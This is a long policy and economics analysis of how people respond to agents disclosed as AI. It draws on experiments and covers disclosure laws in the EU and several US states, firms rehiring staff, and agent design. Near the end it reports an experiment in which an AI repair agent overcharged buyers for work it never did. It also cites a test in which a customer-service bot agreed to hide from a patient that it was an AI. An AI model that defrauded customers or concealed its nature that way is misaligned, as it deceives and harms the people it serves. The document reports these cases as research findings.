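In groups of one "AI" and two "humans", the "AI" earned about 15 pence less than a member of an all-human group and each "human" earned about 8 pence more, so the group's total earnings did not fall.

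Only the all-AI groups had a noticeable loss, about 11 pence per group, or nearly 5%. No player in these groups could profit from a better label, so this may be value that no one gained. The evidence is thin, though, because the difference is 3.7 pence per player and the published margins of error imply a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 7.5 pence.

If the loss is real, most of it probably came from delay, since the points lost value every second. When all three players in an all-AI group joined the deal, they shared about £2.47 of the original £3.06, compared with £2.56 in all-human groups. At the rate the points shrank, that means the all-AI groups took about 23 seconds to agree, compared with 20 for the all-human groups. Tentative deals between two "AIs" also failed more often than those between two "humans" (18.0% compared with 13.4%). Perhaps players who saw only AIs held out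 longer because they expected software to concede.

### When a firm gains by replacing its callers

A firm that thinks of replacing its human callers with a disclosed AI doesn't need to separate transfers from lost value. It gains only if

saving per call > share of sales lost × expected margin per call.

The expected margin is the profit on a sale, before the cost of calling, times the chance of making one. If a loan earns $100 and one call in twenty sells it, the margin is $5 per call. With an 80% loss of sales, as in the 2019 sales calls, the AI would have to save the firm more than

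0.797 × $5 = $3.99

per call. With an 11% loss it would have to save only

0.11 × $5 = $0.55.

These figures are illustrations, not estimates for any real firm. The 11% comes from a drop in truck drivers' responses, not sales, and the freight platform lost hardly any willing drivers. But the range matters because a firm that saves $2 on each call should keep its people in the first case and replace them in the second.

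It also matters whom the AI replaces. In the sales calls, the undisclosed chatbot matched proficient workers and sold four times as much as inexperienced ones. If a proficient worker's call has an expected margin of $5, a beginner's has $1.25 and the disclosed chatbot's has

(1 − 0.797) × $5 = $1.02.

The firm would lose less than 25 cents of margin per call by replacing the beginner. Even a very large penalty could therefore protect experienced sellers from replacement without protecting beginners, which is a problem for a firm that needs beginners to become experienced sellers.

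A firm may also use AI to call people it never paid staff to call. It has no earlier sales from such calls to lose, and on these figures the calls are profitable if each costs less than $1.02. Customers' dislike of AI callers may therefore not prevent many AI calls.

The saving from using AI instead of human agents could shrink. Gartner (2026), a research and consulting company, forecasts that generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolved customer enquiry by 2030, which is more than many offshore human agents cost. It expects this because data centres will become more expensive, AI vendors will stop subsidising their prices, and firms will give AI more complicated work. If that happens, some firms will save nothing by using AI, and even a slight customer bias against it will make human agents the better choice for them. However, the forecast covers only service enquiries, and firms could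 still use cheaper models for easy calls.

### Who ends up paying

The firm that uses the AI bears the loss at first, but in a competitive market much of it will reach customers through prices. Suppose that a call costs $6 with a human and $2 with an AI, and that 30% of customers insist on a human. The average call then costs

0.7 × $2 + 0.3 × $6 = $3.20.

If the firm spreads the extra cost of human-handled calls equally across all customers, those who accept the AI pay $1.20 more than their own calls cost, and those who insist on a human pay $2.80 less than theirs. A separate charge for human contact would end the subsidy, but people who need a human because the voice agent can't understand their speech would also have to pay it.

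People who send an agent to bargain for them can lose directly. AI players that the instructions described as delegates of humans earned £0.730 per round, about 17% less than the £0.878 earned by players labelled human.

Suppose a woman would gain £60 by spending an hour renegotiating her broadband contract. With a 17% penalty, an equally skilled agent would gain her about £50, so using it is still worthwhile if avoiding the hour of haggling is worth more than £10 to her. Someone who uses an agent because she struggles with the language may have no better option.

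Human workers may gain from the bias. In the example with the 80% loss, customers' reluctance protects a proficient seller's job until the AI saves $3.99 a call, and the firm's owners and customers pay for that protection. So far, job cuts have been less common than headlines suggest. National Technology News' *50% of firms will rehire staff laid off due to AI by 2027* reports an October 2025 Gartner survey of 321 customer-service leaders, only a fifth of whom had reduced their staff because of AI. Customers' bias may be one reason, but the software's limits may be another.

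### Lying to a machine

Customers can also cost a firm money by lying to its AI. In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018) asked 468 people from two Zurich universities to toss a coin ten times at home and report the results. Each success they reported earned them 2 Swiss francs, and nobody could check their reports. Some reported to a person by voice call or typed chat. Others used an online form or called a robot that played recordings of the experimenters' voices.

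If people report a share m of their failed tosses as successes, the reported success rate p will be

p = 0.5 + 0.5 × m, so m = 2p − 1.

By this measure, people lied about 7.6% of failed tosses when they called a person and 11.8% when they typed to one. They lied about 20.2% when they called the robot and 23.4% when they filled in the form. In the round of the experiment that included the robot, callers claimed 60.1% successes to it and 54.0% to a person, which cost the experimenters an extra

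(0.601 − 0.540) × 10 × 2 = 1.22 francs

per participant, or about 11%. An insurer whose claims rose by anything like that much would need a large saving on staff to make up for it, and honest policyholders would probably pay higher premiums.

People seem to have cheated more with machines because no person was there to think badly of them. It doesn't look like hostility to machines, since they cheated about as much on a plain form as with a talking robot. Of those who reported to a machine, 20.9% claimed eight or more successes, compared with 8.4% of those who reported to a person. Luck alone would produce about 5.5%. Claims of six or seven, which are more believable, were about equally common in both groups. However, the data date from 2013 and 2014, and the robot could not express doubt. An agent that asks a sensible follow-up question might make people more careful.

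Newer evidence supports the same explanation but measures only intentions. *No one is watching* (Espartel, Rohden and Araújo, 2026) found that people reported more willingness to behave unethically towards an AI service agent than towards an employee, because they felt less judged. The effect was strongest when a lie was hard to detect and the person's self-image depended little on being moral. A shop that tracks its parcels would therefore risk less by using an AI agent for complaints than a shop that has to take customers' word that a parcel never arrived.

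In a second experiment, Maréchal and colleagues let people choose between the form and a call to a person. About half chose each, but people were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form for each additional success they had claimed in an earlier round. The researchers suggest that firms could audit customers who avoid human staff. Avoiding staff seems a poor reason to suspect someone, because a person who had claimed eight successes was only about 12 points more likely to choose the form than one who had claimed five, and many honest people hate phone calls.

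### Firms that brought people back

Some firms that moved to AI have started hiring people again. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had boasted that AI let it shed more than a thousand employees. Fortune (2025) reported that it was hiring again so that customers could always talk to a human. Customers' taste may not be the only reason, since the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, also said that too much attention to cost had led to "lower quality", according to CX Dive. Klarna has not given up on AI, as March (2025) makes clear in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*.

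The Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would replace 45 customer-service workers with a voice bot, which it said was reducing calls to staff. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* reports the workers' account that calls were rising and that managers offered overtime and put team leaders on the phones. The bank later confirmed to Information Age that its decision had been wrong. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that the bank let the workers choose between staying and taking a voluntary buyout. Callers may have refused to deal with the bot, or the bot may have failed to help them. The bank could find out by counting how many callers asked for a person before the bot had tried to help.

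Surveys of rehiring mostly point to AI's performance as the cause. Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026) reports research by the recruitment firm Robert Half, which found that almost a third of American and Canadian hiring managers who had cut a role mainly because of AI later refilled it or a similar one. Their most common reason was that AI needed more oversight and quality control than they had expected. They also missed the relationship skills of human workers, which could partly reflect customers' preference for people. Robert Half earns money when firms hire, so it has a financial interest in this finding.

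In *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants ...*, Bussewitz (2026) reports that Ford hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after its AI quality-control tools fell short. Customers' bias could not have played a part in this reversal. Bussewitz also notes that firms often keep such reversals quiet, so nobody knows how common they are, and that workers who consider returning ask for more money. Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed job cuts to AI will rehire people for similar work under different job titles, but adds that the wider economy influenced most recent cuts. If AI was only the excuse for a cut, later rehiring is weak evidence about customers or software.

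### Hidden identities and AI buyers

An AI agent could hide a seller's race or sex from her customers, just as it can hide a buyer's from a seller. In the travel-agency experiment, a female name halved a sales agent's purchases. A woman who sold through an AI with a neutral name would avoid that loss, so she would sell more than under her own name if the AI penalty were below 50%. She would sell 83% as much as a man if the penalty were 17%, but only 20% as much if it were 80%. These figures come from very different settings, so they show only that selling through an AI could help or hurt her. The AI would also need to seem gender-neutral, since Godazgar and colleagues cite evidence that the gender people assign to an AI affects how others cooperate with it.

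Anonymity also makes discrimination harder to prove in court. As *Private Again* explains, an American plaintiff usually has to show that a seller treated her worse than a similar customer from another group, or that its practices harmed her group as a whole. A retailer that deals only with anonymous agents has no records that could show either, even if discrimination still occurs, perhaps through delivery addresses. *Private Again* also warns that the people most exposed to discrimination may be the least able to afford a protective agent.

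AI agents may also gain when the buyer is an AI. In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) gave language models pairs of descriptions of the same product, one by a person and one by a model, and asked which product to choose. GPT-4 chose the product with the GPT-4 description 88% of the time. Human research assistants, who didn't know who had written what, chose it in 30% of the cases where they had a preference. For summaries of scientific papers, the figures were much closer, at 77% for GPT-4 and 65% for the humans, so the models may simply have written better summaries.

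Suppose a share s of buyers let such a model choose and the rest choose for themselves. The AI-written description wins half the time when

0.88 × s + 0.30 × (1 − s) = 0.50,

which gives an s of about 35%. Above that share, a seller would do better to let the AI write. The models are old and the human raters were few, so the threshold is only an illustration. The advantage also goes to anyone who uses AI to write, including a person who then sells in her own name. It does not compensate a firm whose AI callers lose sales to human customers.

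### What an economy-wide estimate would need

These costs can't simply be added up into a figure for a whole economy. An estimate would need to account for how often people knowingly deal with AI agents, how much is at stake, and how much of any shortfall comes from bias rather than poor software. It would also need to include the wages of staff firms keep only for customers who refuse AI, and subtract the gains from hidden identities and AI buyers.

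Measuring the total cost of the bias would also require tracking the customers who leave. Suppose a lender discloses that it uses an AI agent and loses 80 loans as a result, each with a margin of $100. If all 80 customers borrow from competitors on the same terms, the competitors gain the $8,000 that the lender loses. If the customers instead go without loans that would have helped them, nobody earns the $8,000, and the customers lose whatever the loans were worth to them beyond the price. The lender's own records look the same in both cases. Credit registers that cover every lender could show where the borrowers went, but few other markets keep such records.

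## Whether the law should require agents to say they are AI

A lender that loses customers by disclosing that its callers are AI could stop disclosing it, but that may now be illegal in the European Union and some American states. Legislators wrote these laws mainly to prevent deception, but the laws also affect how many agents face a penalty for being AI.

### What the law requires in December 2026

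The broadest disclosure duty comes from Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 50*, providers must design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know, by the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. The provider is the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, so a shop that buys a ready-made chatbot is usually not responsible. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. It exempts some crime-fighting systems and cases where a reasonably observant person would obviously know they were dealing with an AI.

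The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) narrowly interpret the exception for obvious cases, applying it only when an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with AI. A help-desk chatbot does not qualify. Calling the software an "assistant" is too vague, and a notice in the terms and conditions is not enough. An agent that makes bookings or negotiates must also disclose whom it acts for. Staff who review AI-written replies and send them themselves don't have to mention the AI, because it is then a tool rather than a counterpart.

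Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a start-up with a turnover of €1 million could be fined at most €30,000.

The United States has no equivalent federal law, and state rules differ a good deal.

| Law | Who must disclose | When | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
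| California's bot law | Anyone who uses a bot online to sell or to influence a vote | If they would otherwise be deceiving people | None of its own |
| California's AB 1609, from 2027 | Businesses with revenue above $500 million | If a reasonable person is likely to be misled | $5,000, then $10,000 for each further violation |
| Utah | Businesses that sell to consumers | If a customer clearly asks | $2,500 per violation |
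| Maine | Anyone who trades with consumers | If a reasonable consumer may be misled | $10,000 per intentional violation |

California's bot law took effect in July 2019 (Akin Gump, *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots*, 2019). Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, a seller breaks the law only by hiding a bot's identity to deceive people about the content of its message. A chatbot that passed as human but described a loan honestly would probably comply. The law also applies only online, so it does not cover phone calls.

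A 2025 bill, AB 410, would have gone much further. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) explains that it would have required every bot to disclose that it was a bot before any interaction and to answer truthfully when asked. According to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025), the Assembly passed the bill 77 to 2, but a Senate committee held it back that August.

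The Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires most businesses to disclose that a customer is dealing with an AI only if the customer clearly asks. People in licensed occupations must disclose this at the start if the AI collects sensitive data or gives advice on matters such as health or money. Utah's law covers only AI that produces unscripted replies, so it might not cover software like the Chinese debt collector, which answered from a script. The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) probably would, since it applies to any computer technology that may lead a reasonable consumer to think they are dealing with a human.

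Maine's general law on unfair trade practices, the Maine Legislature's *Injunction; procedures*, sets the penalty for breaking the state's rule. The maximum fine is large compared with the $3.99 per call that disclosure cost a firm in the earlier example. A firm would lose money by staying silent if Maine imposed that fine for more than about one call in 2,500. But the attorney general has to prove that each violation was intentional, so actual fines may be much rarer.

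Federal law regulates AI phone calls mainly by requiring consent. Callers may not use an artificial or recorded voice on a home line without the prior consent of the person they call, unless an exception applies (Federal Communications Commission [FCC], 2024). An FCC proposal published in September 2024 sought to make callers disclose AI-generated calls as well, and to protect people with disabilities who use AI to make phone calls (Federal Register, 2024).

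*FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the FCC was considering a request to loosen the consent rule so that political groups could make unsolicited calls to mobile phones with AI-generated voices. The Club for Growth, the conservative group behind the request, argued that this would help campaigns reach voters in more languages.

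### California's right to reach a person

A customer who learns that she is talking to an AI may have no way to reach a person. From 1 January 2027, AB 1609 will require large businesses to let Californians ask for a person during business hours, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026). The business must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day. Once a customer has reached a person, the business must also try to keep each further wait under 15 minutes and the total wait under an hour.

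Businesses can meet the law's good-faith standard with "commercially reasonable and practicable" arrangements. Only public prosecutors can sue. The right doesn't apply to requests by email or voicemail, to credit-reporting agencies, or to most dealings with hospitals, and businesses can still use an AI to answer every call. California already had a narrower rule, described by Restaurant Dive, that lets customers of food-delivery platforms reach a human if automation fails to solve their problem.

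Disclosing that an agent is an AI takes a few seconds, and the main drawback for the firm is that some customers react badly. A right to reach a person requires the firm to pay staff, and competition may lead it to pass that cost on to customers who are happy with the AI. Unlike disclosure, the right also helps people who already know they are dealing with an AI and can't get it to understand them.

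The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609* (2026) says of chatbots that "everybody hates them". That is too strong, given how many job applicants in the Philippines chose the AI interviewer. The committee also quotes a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% preferred to wait at least a minute for a person over getting an AI at once. Of those, only 16% would wait 11 minutes or more, which is

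0.81 × 0.16 = 13%

of everyone in the survey. If people behave as they say, most of those who prefer a person would settle for the AI before 15 minutes had passed. The rule would then mainly help people with a strong preference or a problem that the AI can't solve. People who have already tried the AI and failed would presumably wait longer than the survey suggests.

Industry groups mainly objected to the time limits. The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) criticised an earlier version that allowed only five minutes. A business coalition led by CalChamber (2026) called the limits arbitrary and wanted businesses to be able to let an AI try first. A shorter limit would make it easier for customers to act on a preference for humans, but firms would need more idle staff to meet it. With a 15-minute limit, someone who values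 her time at $20 an hour loses up to $5 worth of time waiting for a person, or less if she can do something else meanwhile.

AI suppliers are already adapting. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. A business therefore doesn't pay for both the AI and a human when a customer switches to a human, although Zendesk earns more if the customer stays with the AI.

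### Bots that did better when people thought they were human

Researchers were studying the drawbacks of disclosure before most of these laws existed. In *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people each play at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a single partner. About half played with a human and half with a bot. The researchers told some people the truth about their partner and others the opposite, which separated the effect of the label from the effect of the partner's behaviour.

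The bot's learning algorithm rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional lapses and punished long runs of defection. People cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans, averaged across partners labelled as bots and as humans. But they cooperated about 10 percentage points less when they believed their partner was a bot. A bot won more cooperation than a real human if it passed as human, but less if people knew what it was. Known bots caught up only late in the game, because cooperation between humans had declined by then.

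The bot's reactions probably widened the gap. Its algorithm started with the payoff from mutual cooperation as its target and lowered the target whenever people didn't cooperate. As the target fell, the bot did less to restore cooperation. The target fell further when people knew they were playing a bot, so a small bias could grow over the rounds. But this can't explain the whole gap, because people already cooperated less with supposed bots in the second round, even when the partner's first move had been the same.

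Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also tried a remedy, telling another 190 people that data suggested players did better if they treated the bot like a human. These people behaved much like those who weren't told this. The advice seems sound, since people who cooperated more with bots tended to earn more, although cooperating may not have caused the higher earnings.

The researchers suggest that people might agree to let machines hide what they are if they value the efficiency enough. Asking for permission at the start of a call would reveal that the caller is a machine, so people would have to agree to a general policy in advance. A bank could, for example, ask new customers whether they mind not being told. But Article 50 has no exception for customers who agree, and someone who answers an AI's call may never have dealt with the person or company it represents.

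### Hiding a group or revealing it

Laws and policies against discrimination often hide the trait that prompts it. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues give the example of orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen so the jury can't see whether a musician is a man or a woman. Disclosure laws instead require the agent to reveal the trait that customers may hold against it.

The difference is justified because an audition screen protects a musician who would suffer from prejudice, while a disclosure law protects the person who hears the disclosure. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues see no need to be fair to machines for their own sake, and the principal could have hired a person instead of using an agent.

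Hiding information can also harm third parties. Many American states and cities have "ban the box" rules, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after such rules began. Among employers that had to remove the question, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar black applicants before the change and 43% more afterwards. Without access to records, some employers apparently used race to guess who had one, which hurt black applicants without a record.

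Doleac and Hansen (2020) estimated that these rules reduced employment among young black men without a college degree by 3.4 percentage points. Other researchers have found smaller effects or none, so the harm to employment is less certain than the change in callbacks. Still, when the law denies employers accurate information, they can use a crude substitute.

If AI agents could legally stay silent, customers would presumably listen for signs of a machine, such as a flat voice or a scripted reply. Suppose a customer values a call with a human at $10 and a call with an AI at $6, and that half of all flat-voiced callers are AI agents. She will value a call from any of them at

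0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × $6 = $8,

so a human who happens to sound flat loses $2. Reliable disclosure would give the $2 back to the human and take it from the AI.

Customers already mistake human workers for AI, and one call-centre worker was accused of being an AI by her customers. Workers with unfamiliar accents or strict scripts would probably suffer most from this mistake. The comparison with "ban the box" therefore favours disclosure, at least for human workers who sound like machines. Disclosure would not help someone who speaks through a synthetic voice because of a disability if customers assumed that every such voice was an AI agent.

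### When firms disclose without a law

Firms might disclose that they use AI even if nobody required it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that sellers who can easily prove their quality may reveal it fully. The best sellers disclose first. Buyers then think less of the sellers who stay silent, which gives the best of those a reason to disclose too, and this continues until only the worst sellers are silent.

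With the $10 human and the $6 AI, suppose that a share *s* of all callers are AI agents and nobody says what they are. A call is then worth

10 − 4*s*

dollars to the customer. If half of all callers are AI agents, that is $8, and the first firm to prove that its callers are human gains $2. Once every firm with human callers has done so, customers know that a silent caller is an AI and value the call at $6. Silence has then told them as much as a disclosure would have.

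The gain from being the first to prove that a caller is human is 4*s* dollars, where *s* is the share of callers that are AI agents. It rises from 40 cents when *s* is a tenth to $3.20 when it is four fifths. Human receptionists might therefore start to advertise that they are human without a disclosure law, as the companies that sell their services already do.

However, the argument depends on proof, and a caller's claim to be human proves very little because an AI can make the same claim. The California committee cites a test by WIRED in which a customer-service bot from Bland AI agreed to hide from a patient that it was an AI. A ban on AI agents claiming to be human could make human workers' claims believable, and customers could then draw their own conclusions about callers who say nothing. AB 1609 includes such a ban for large businesses, and Utah's rule has a similar effect when customers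 ask.

Customers may not draw the right conclusion when an agent doesn't say whether it is AI. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory experiment, reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, in which senders could report a number truthfully or say nothing. Senders often hid low numbers, and receivers were not suspicious enough when they did. A customer in a hurry is unlikely to reason better. A law that banned lying but allowed silence would therefore inform alert customers much more than trusting ones.

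A firm may also disclose that its agent is an AI to avoid being caught hiding it. Suppose a call has an expected margin of $5, and a firm that stays silent has a one-in-ten chance of being found out and losing $8 of future business from the customer. Silence then costs the firm an average of 80 cents per call. If disclosure would reduce sales by 11%, it would cost 55 cents, and the firm would earn more by disclosing. If disclosure would reduce sales by 80%, as in the 2019 calls, it would cost about $4, and the firm would earn more by staying silent. A legal duty to disclose therefore changes firms' behaviour most where customers' bias is strongest, which is also where it costs firms the most.

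Some firms gain by disclosing that their agents are AI. An applicant who fears a recruiter's prejudice, or a debtor who is ashamed to talk to a person, may be more willing to answer the phone if they know an AI is calling. These firms don't need a law to make them disclose, though they may need one that stops rivals from passing off people as AI.

### The case for a duty to disclose and the case against it

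The simplest argument for disclosure is that people should be able to decide whom they deal with. If a widower books holidays by phone because he wants company, a firm that secretly gives him an AI isn't selling him what he thinks he is buying. Sales figures don't show his loss, because he still bought the holiday. The argument is weaker for someone who calls to check an opening time, but a short disclosure barely inconveniences her.

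Disclosure may also help against fraud, though less directly than its supporters suggest. The California committee reports that AI-voiced robocall scams took more than $11 million in 2022, and admits that bad actors probably wouldn't disclose. It hopes that disclosures from honest callers will teach people how common AI callers are and make them more careful. A disclosure law also helps prosecutors, because it can be easier to prove that a caller hid an AI than to prove that the caller meant to cheat.

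The main argument against disclosure is that it can prevent trades that would have benefited both sides. The European Commission says one purpose of Article 50 is for people to adjust their trust to suit an AI, but a label achieves this only if people's beliefs about AI are roughly right. Suppose customers expect human agents to resolve 70 out of 100 complaints and AI agents to resolve 60. The table shows how wrong they would be about a good AI agent and a bad one.

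| Complaints the AI resolves | Error if customers think it is human | Error if they know it is an AI |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 too low | 20 too low |
| 50 | 20 too high | 10 too high |

The AI label makes customers' expectations of the good agent less accurate and their expectations of the bad one more accurate. As developers improve AI agents, more of them will resemble the good agent, and disclosure will do more harm until customers adjust their expectations.

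Critics can add that disclosure slows this catching up, because people who hang up on every AI never find out that it has improved. Only those who stay on the line can learn that. Secrecy keeps people on the line, but they learn little about AI if they don't know they are dealing with one. In the partner-choice experiments described earlier, people who couldn't see which candidates were bots credited humans with the bots' generosity.

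People who need something, such as the truck drivers and the callers to AI receptionists, mostly seem to carry on after an agent says it is AI, and they can learn from what happens next. People who receive an unwanted sales call have little reason to stay. Disclosure therefore harms learning most in unsolicited calls, but the case for letting people refuse is also strongest there. A duty to disclose seems justified on balance, because its largest known cost is lost sales from a kind of call that many people would rather not receive, made with software that is now very old. This conclusion would be weaker if a repeat of the 2019 calls with a current agent found a similar loss of sales, especially if the customers who hung up had missed a good offer.

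### Narrower rules

A legislature that wants the benefits of disclosure with fewer lost sales can change when the agent must disclose or what else it must say. Utah's rule requires the agent to disclose if the customer asks, so the firm risks losing only the people who care enough to ask. If one caller in ten asks and all of them hang up, the firm loses 10% of its calls, whereas upfront disclosure reduced sales by 80% in 2019. The weakness is that the people most completely deceived by a realistic voice won't think to ask. Utah also requires a "clear and unambiguous" question, so someone who remarks that the caller sounds a bit odd may get no answer. The European guidelines are stricter and require disclosure whenever the other person seems likely to be confused.

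The law could instead let the agent disclose later in the conversation, which reduced sales less in the 2019 calls. But by then a customer may have told the agent about her debts, or feel too committed to back out. A legislature could require disclosure before any payment or agreement and give the customer a few days to cancel. Firms could not use this approach in the EU, where agents must disclose by the first interaction at the latest.

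An agent could also say how well it performs, for example that it resolves eight in ten billing questions without help. This should correct expectations that are too low, and the hiring experiment by Bohren and colleagues suggests that people respond to accurate averages. The message tested by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues failed, which is a reason for caution, although it only advised people how to behave and gave no figures about the bot. Firms would choose flattering figures unless somebody audited them, and an accurate figure would make customers less willing to use a poor agent. A regulator might want that effect, since it would give firms a reason to buy a better agent.

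An agent can also disclose its principal, as the European guidelines expect of agents that book or negotiate for someone. A related California rule requires automated calls to begin with a human voice giving the name, address and phone number of the organisation behind the call. Naming the principal tells people whom to blame and may remind them that a refusal hurts a real person. In the Osaka experiment, people seemed to refuse less often when that was possible. Disclosure would also help an insurer that hangs up on AI agents because it can't tell whether they act for its customers.

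Requiring an agent to name the person it acts for would make it less useful to people who use agents to avoid discrimination. The European Commission mentions digital credentials that can verify an agent's identity and authority. If such a credential could prove that the agent acts for a real customer without revealing the customer's name, a landlord could check that an enquiry about a flat was genuine before learning whether the customer was called Mohammed or Matthew.

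## How the design of an agent changes the way people treat it

A firm that has to disclose that it uses an AI agent can still influence how people respond to the agent by changing how it behaves, what customers know about it and how easily they can switch to a person. Which change helps depends on whether people dislike the agent, expect too little of it or don't care what happens to it.

### Fair agents and generous agents

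Making an agent generous can fail to win people over if they don't care what happens to the agent. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared generous agents with fair and selfish ones. In the study, 1,152 students in three Chinese cities played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. Before choosing, each player sent two messages to their partner. Half of the students knew whether their partners were humans or "intelligent machines".

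All the agents ran on GPT-4 and differed only in their instructions. "Cooperative" agents aimed for the highest joint payoff, and "selfish" agents aimed for the highest payoff of their own. "Fair" agents considered both sides but slightly favored themselves. The researchers didn't tell any of the agents when to cooperate.

Students who knew what they were playing cooperated with fair agents about as much as others did with humans (the difference of 0.11 standard deviations could be due to chance). They cooperated 0.52 standard deviations less with cooperative agents than with humans, and 0.97 less with selfish ones. The cooperative agents almost always cooperated, and students rated them as more trustworthy and likable than humans. Many students apparently trusted these agents and exploited them anyway, perhaps because they didn't care what a machine earns.

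Fair agents sometimes broke a promise to cooperate, mainly to avoid a risk or an unequal result. Of the three kinds of agent, students cooperated most with the kind that occasionally broke promises. The agents also differed in other ways, and Wang and colleagues describe their findings as correlations, so this result doesn't mean that a firm should make its agent unreliable. A more useful lesson might be that an agent should cooperate with people who cooperate and stop when they don't.

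Students' beliefs about one another may also have affected how they treated the agents. Those who played fair agents guessed that other students cooperated often, while those who played cooperative agents disagreed about whether others cooperated in return or exploited the agent. These guesses predicted a student's own cooperation better than any opinion of the agent did. People may feel less free to exploit an agent when they think others don't, although students may also have guessed that others behaved as they did.

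The title's claim that fair agents "overcome" the penalty is a little too strong. With 144 students in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.34 standard deviations less cooperation with fair agents than with humans to 0.12 more. Most of the gaps that Dvorak and colleagues found in their games fall within that range. Students also broke promises to fair agents more often than promises to humans. Overall cooperation may have been about equal because students reached more agreements with fair agents.

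### Agreeing on a plan

The students in China could chat with every agent, so conversation alone didn't protect the cooperative ones. Conversation seems to have helped much more in the experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, where people played the same partner repeatedly. Their 234 participants each played seven games, and each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round. The AI partner ran on GPT-5.2.

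| Partner | Chat | Rounds in which participants cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| AI | None | 49% |
| AI | Once, before the game | 84% |
| AI | Before every round | 85% |
| Human | Before every round | 76% |

Repetition gives even a selfish player a reason to cooperate. Each player earned 30 points a round if both cooperated and 17 if both defected, while a player who defected against a cooperator earned 37. Defecting therefore gained 37 − 30 = 7 points at once. If the partner responded by defecting for the rest of the game, each later round paid 13 points less, and a game lasted four more rounds on average. The expected loss was

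4 × 13 = 52 points.

The AI nearly always cooperated in the first round, and in the games without chat it nearly always punished a defection, often until the game ended. Defecting was therefore usually a mistake. Yet about 40% of participants who couldn't chat with the AI played as if they had decided to defect throughout, compared with almost none of those who could. People probably didn't know how the AI would respond until it told them. If so, chat worked by correcting their expectations, though the researchers didn't ask participants what they expected.

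The comparison has some weaknesses. Anwar and Georgalos ran the AI games with chat in Lancaster and the other two groups in Birmingham. A difference between the two sets of students is very unlikely to explain the 35-point rise, but it might explain why people cooperated 8 points more with the AI than with a human. The 8-point gap also shrank to 3 points in the last three games. No group played humans without chat, so the experiment can't show whether people cooperate less with AI than with humans when there is no chat.

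Anwar and Georgalos report that speakers who promised to cooperate if their partner did kept their word 94 to 98% of the time, while speakers who threatened to punish a defection carried out the threat only half the time. These figures combine messages from people and the AI, so they don't show that people feel bound by promises to an AI. In the games with a single chat, the paper's percentages imply that only about 23 of the 441 contributions containing a conditional promise came from people. The high rate of kept promises mostly reflects the AI's reliability, so it doesn't contradict the evidence that borrowers broke promises to an AI debt collector.

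A purchasing agent could use the same approach by telling a supplier that it will keep ordering as long as deliveries arrive on time, and then doing so. A supplier who deals with the agent every month has a selfish reason to cooperate, but someone who gets a single sales call from an agent doesn't, because she will probably never deal with it again.

### Publishing what an agent is trying to do

A driver whose car won't start may not know whether it needs a new fuse or a new engine. Even after the repair, she may not know whether a cheaper one would have worked. Economists call services like this *credence goods*, because the buyer has to rely on the seller to tell her what she needs. A dishonest seller can do too little, do too much, or charge for work he didn't do.

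Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, created small markets of this kind. Each buyer had either a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and only the expert could tell which. Solving the problem was worth 10 points to the buyer. A small repair cost the expert 2 points and fixed only small problems, while a big repair cost 6 and fixed either kind. Buyers saw each expert's prices, then either committed to an expert or stayed out of the market and received 1.6 points.

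Buyers were less likely to approach AI experts than human ones only when they had to trust the experts not to cheat. When no rule prevented cheating, 66% of buyers approached an expert if the experts were human, compared with 44 to 50% if they were AI agents, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and earned money for a person. When experts had to fix whatever problem the buyer had, about 78% of buyers approached one, whether the experts were human or AI.

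Buyers had good reason to distrust the AI, which was instructed to maximise the expert's earnings. In its basic version, it set prices of 3 points for a small repair and 5 for a big one, then always did the small repair and charged for the big one. A buyer gained 5 points if her problem was small and lost 5 if it was big, so on average she earned nothing and would have done better to stay out. Most human experts were honest, although they had the same opportunity to cheat. Buyers who avoided the AI for this reason were practising accurate statistical discrimination, and a friendlier manner in the AI would only have made them easier to cheat. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the AI label, because the human experts also set different prices.

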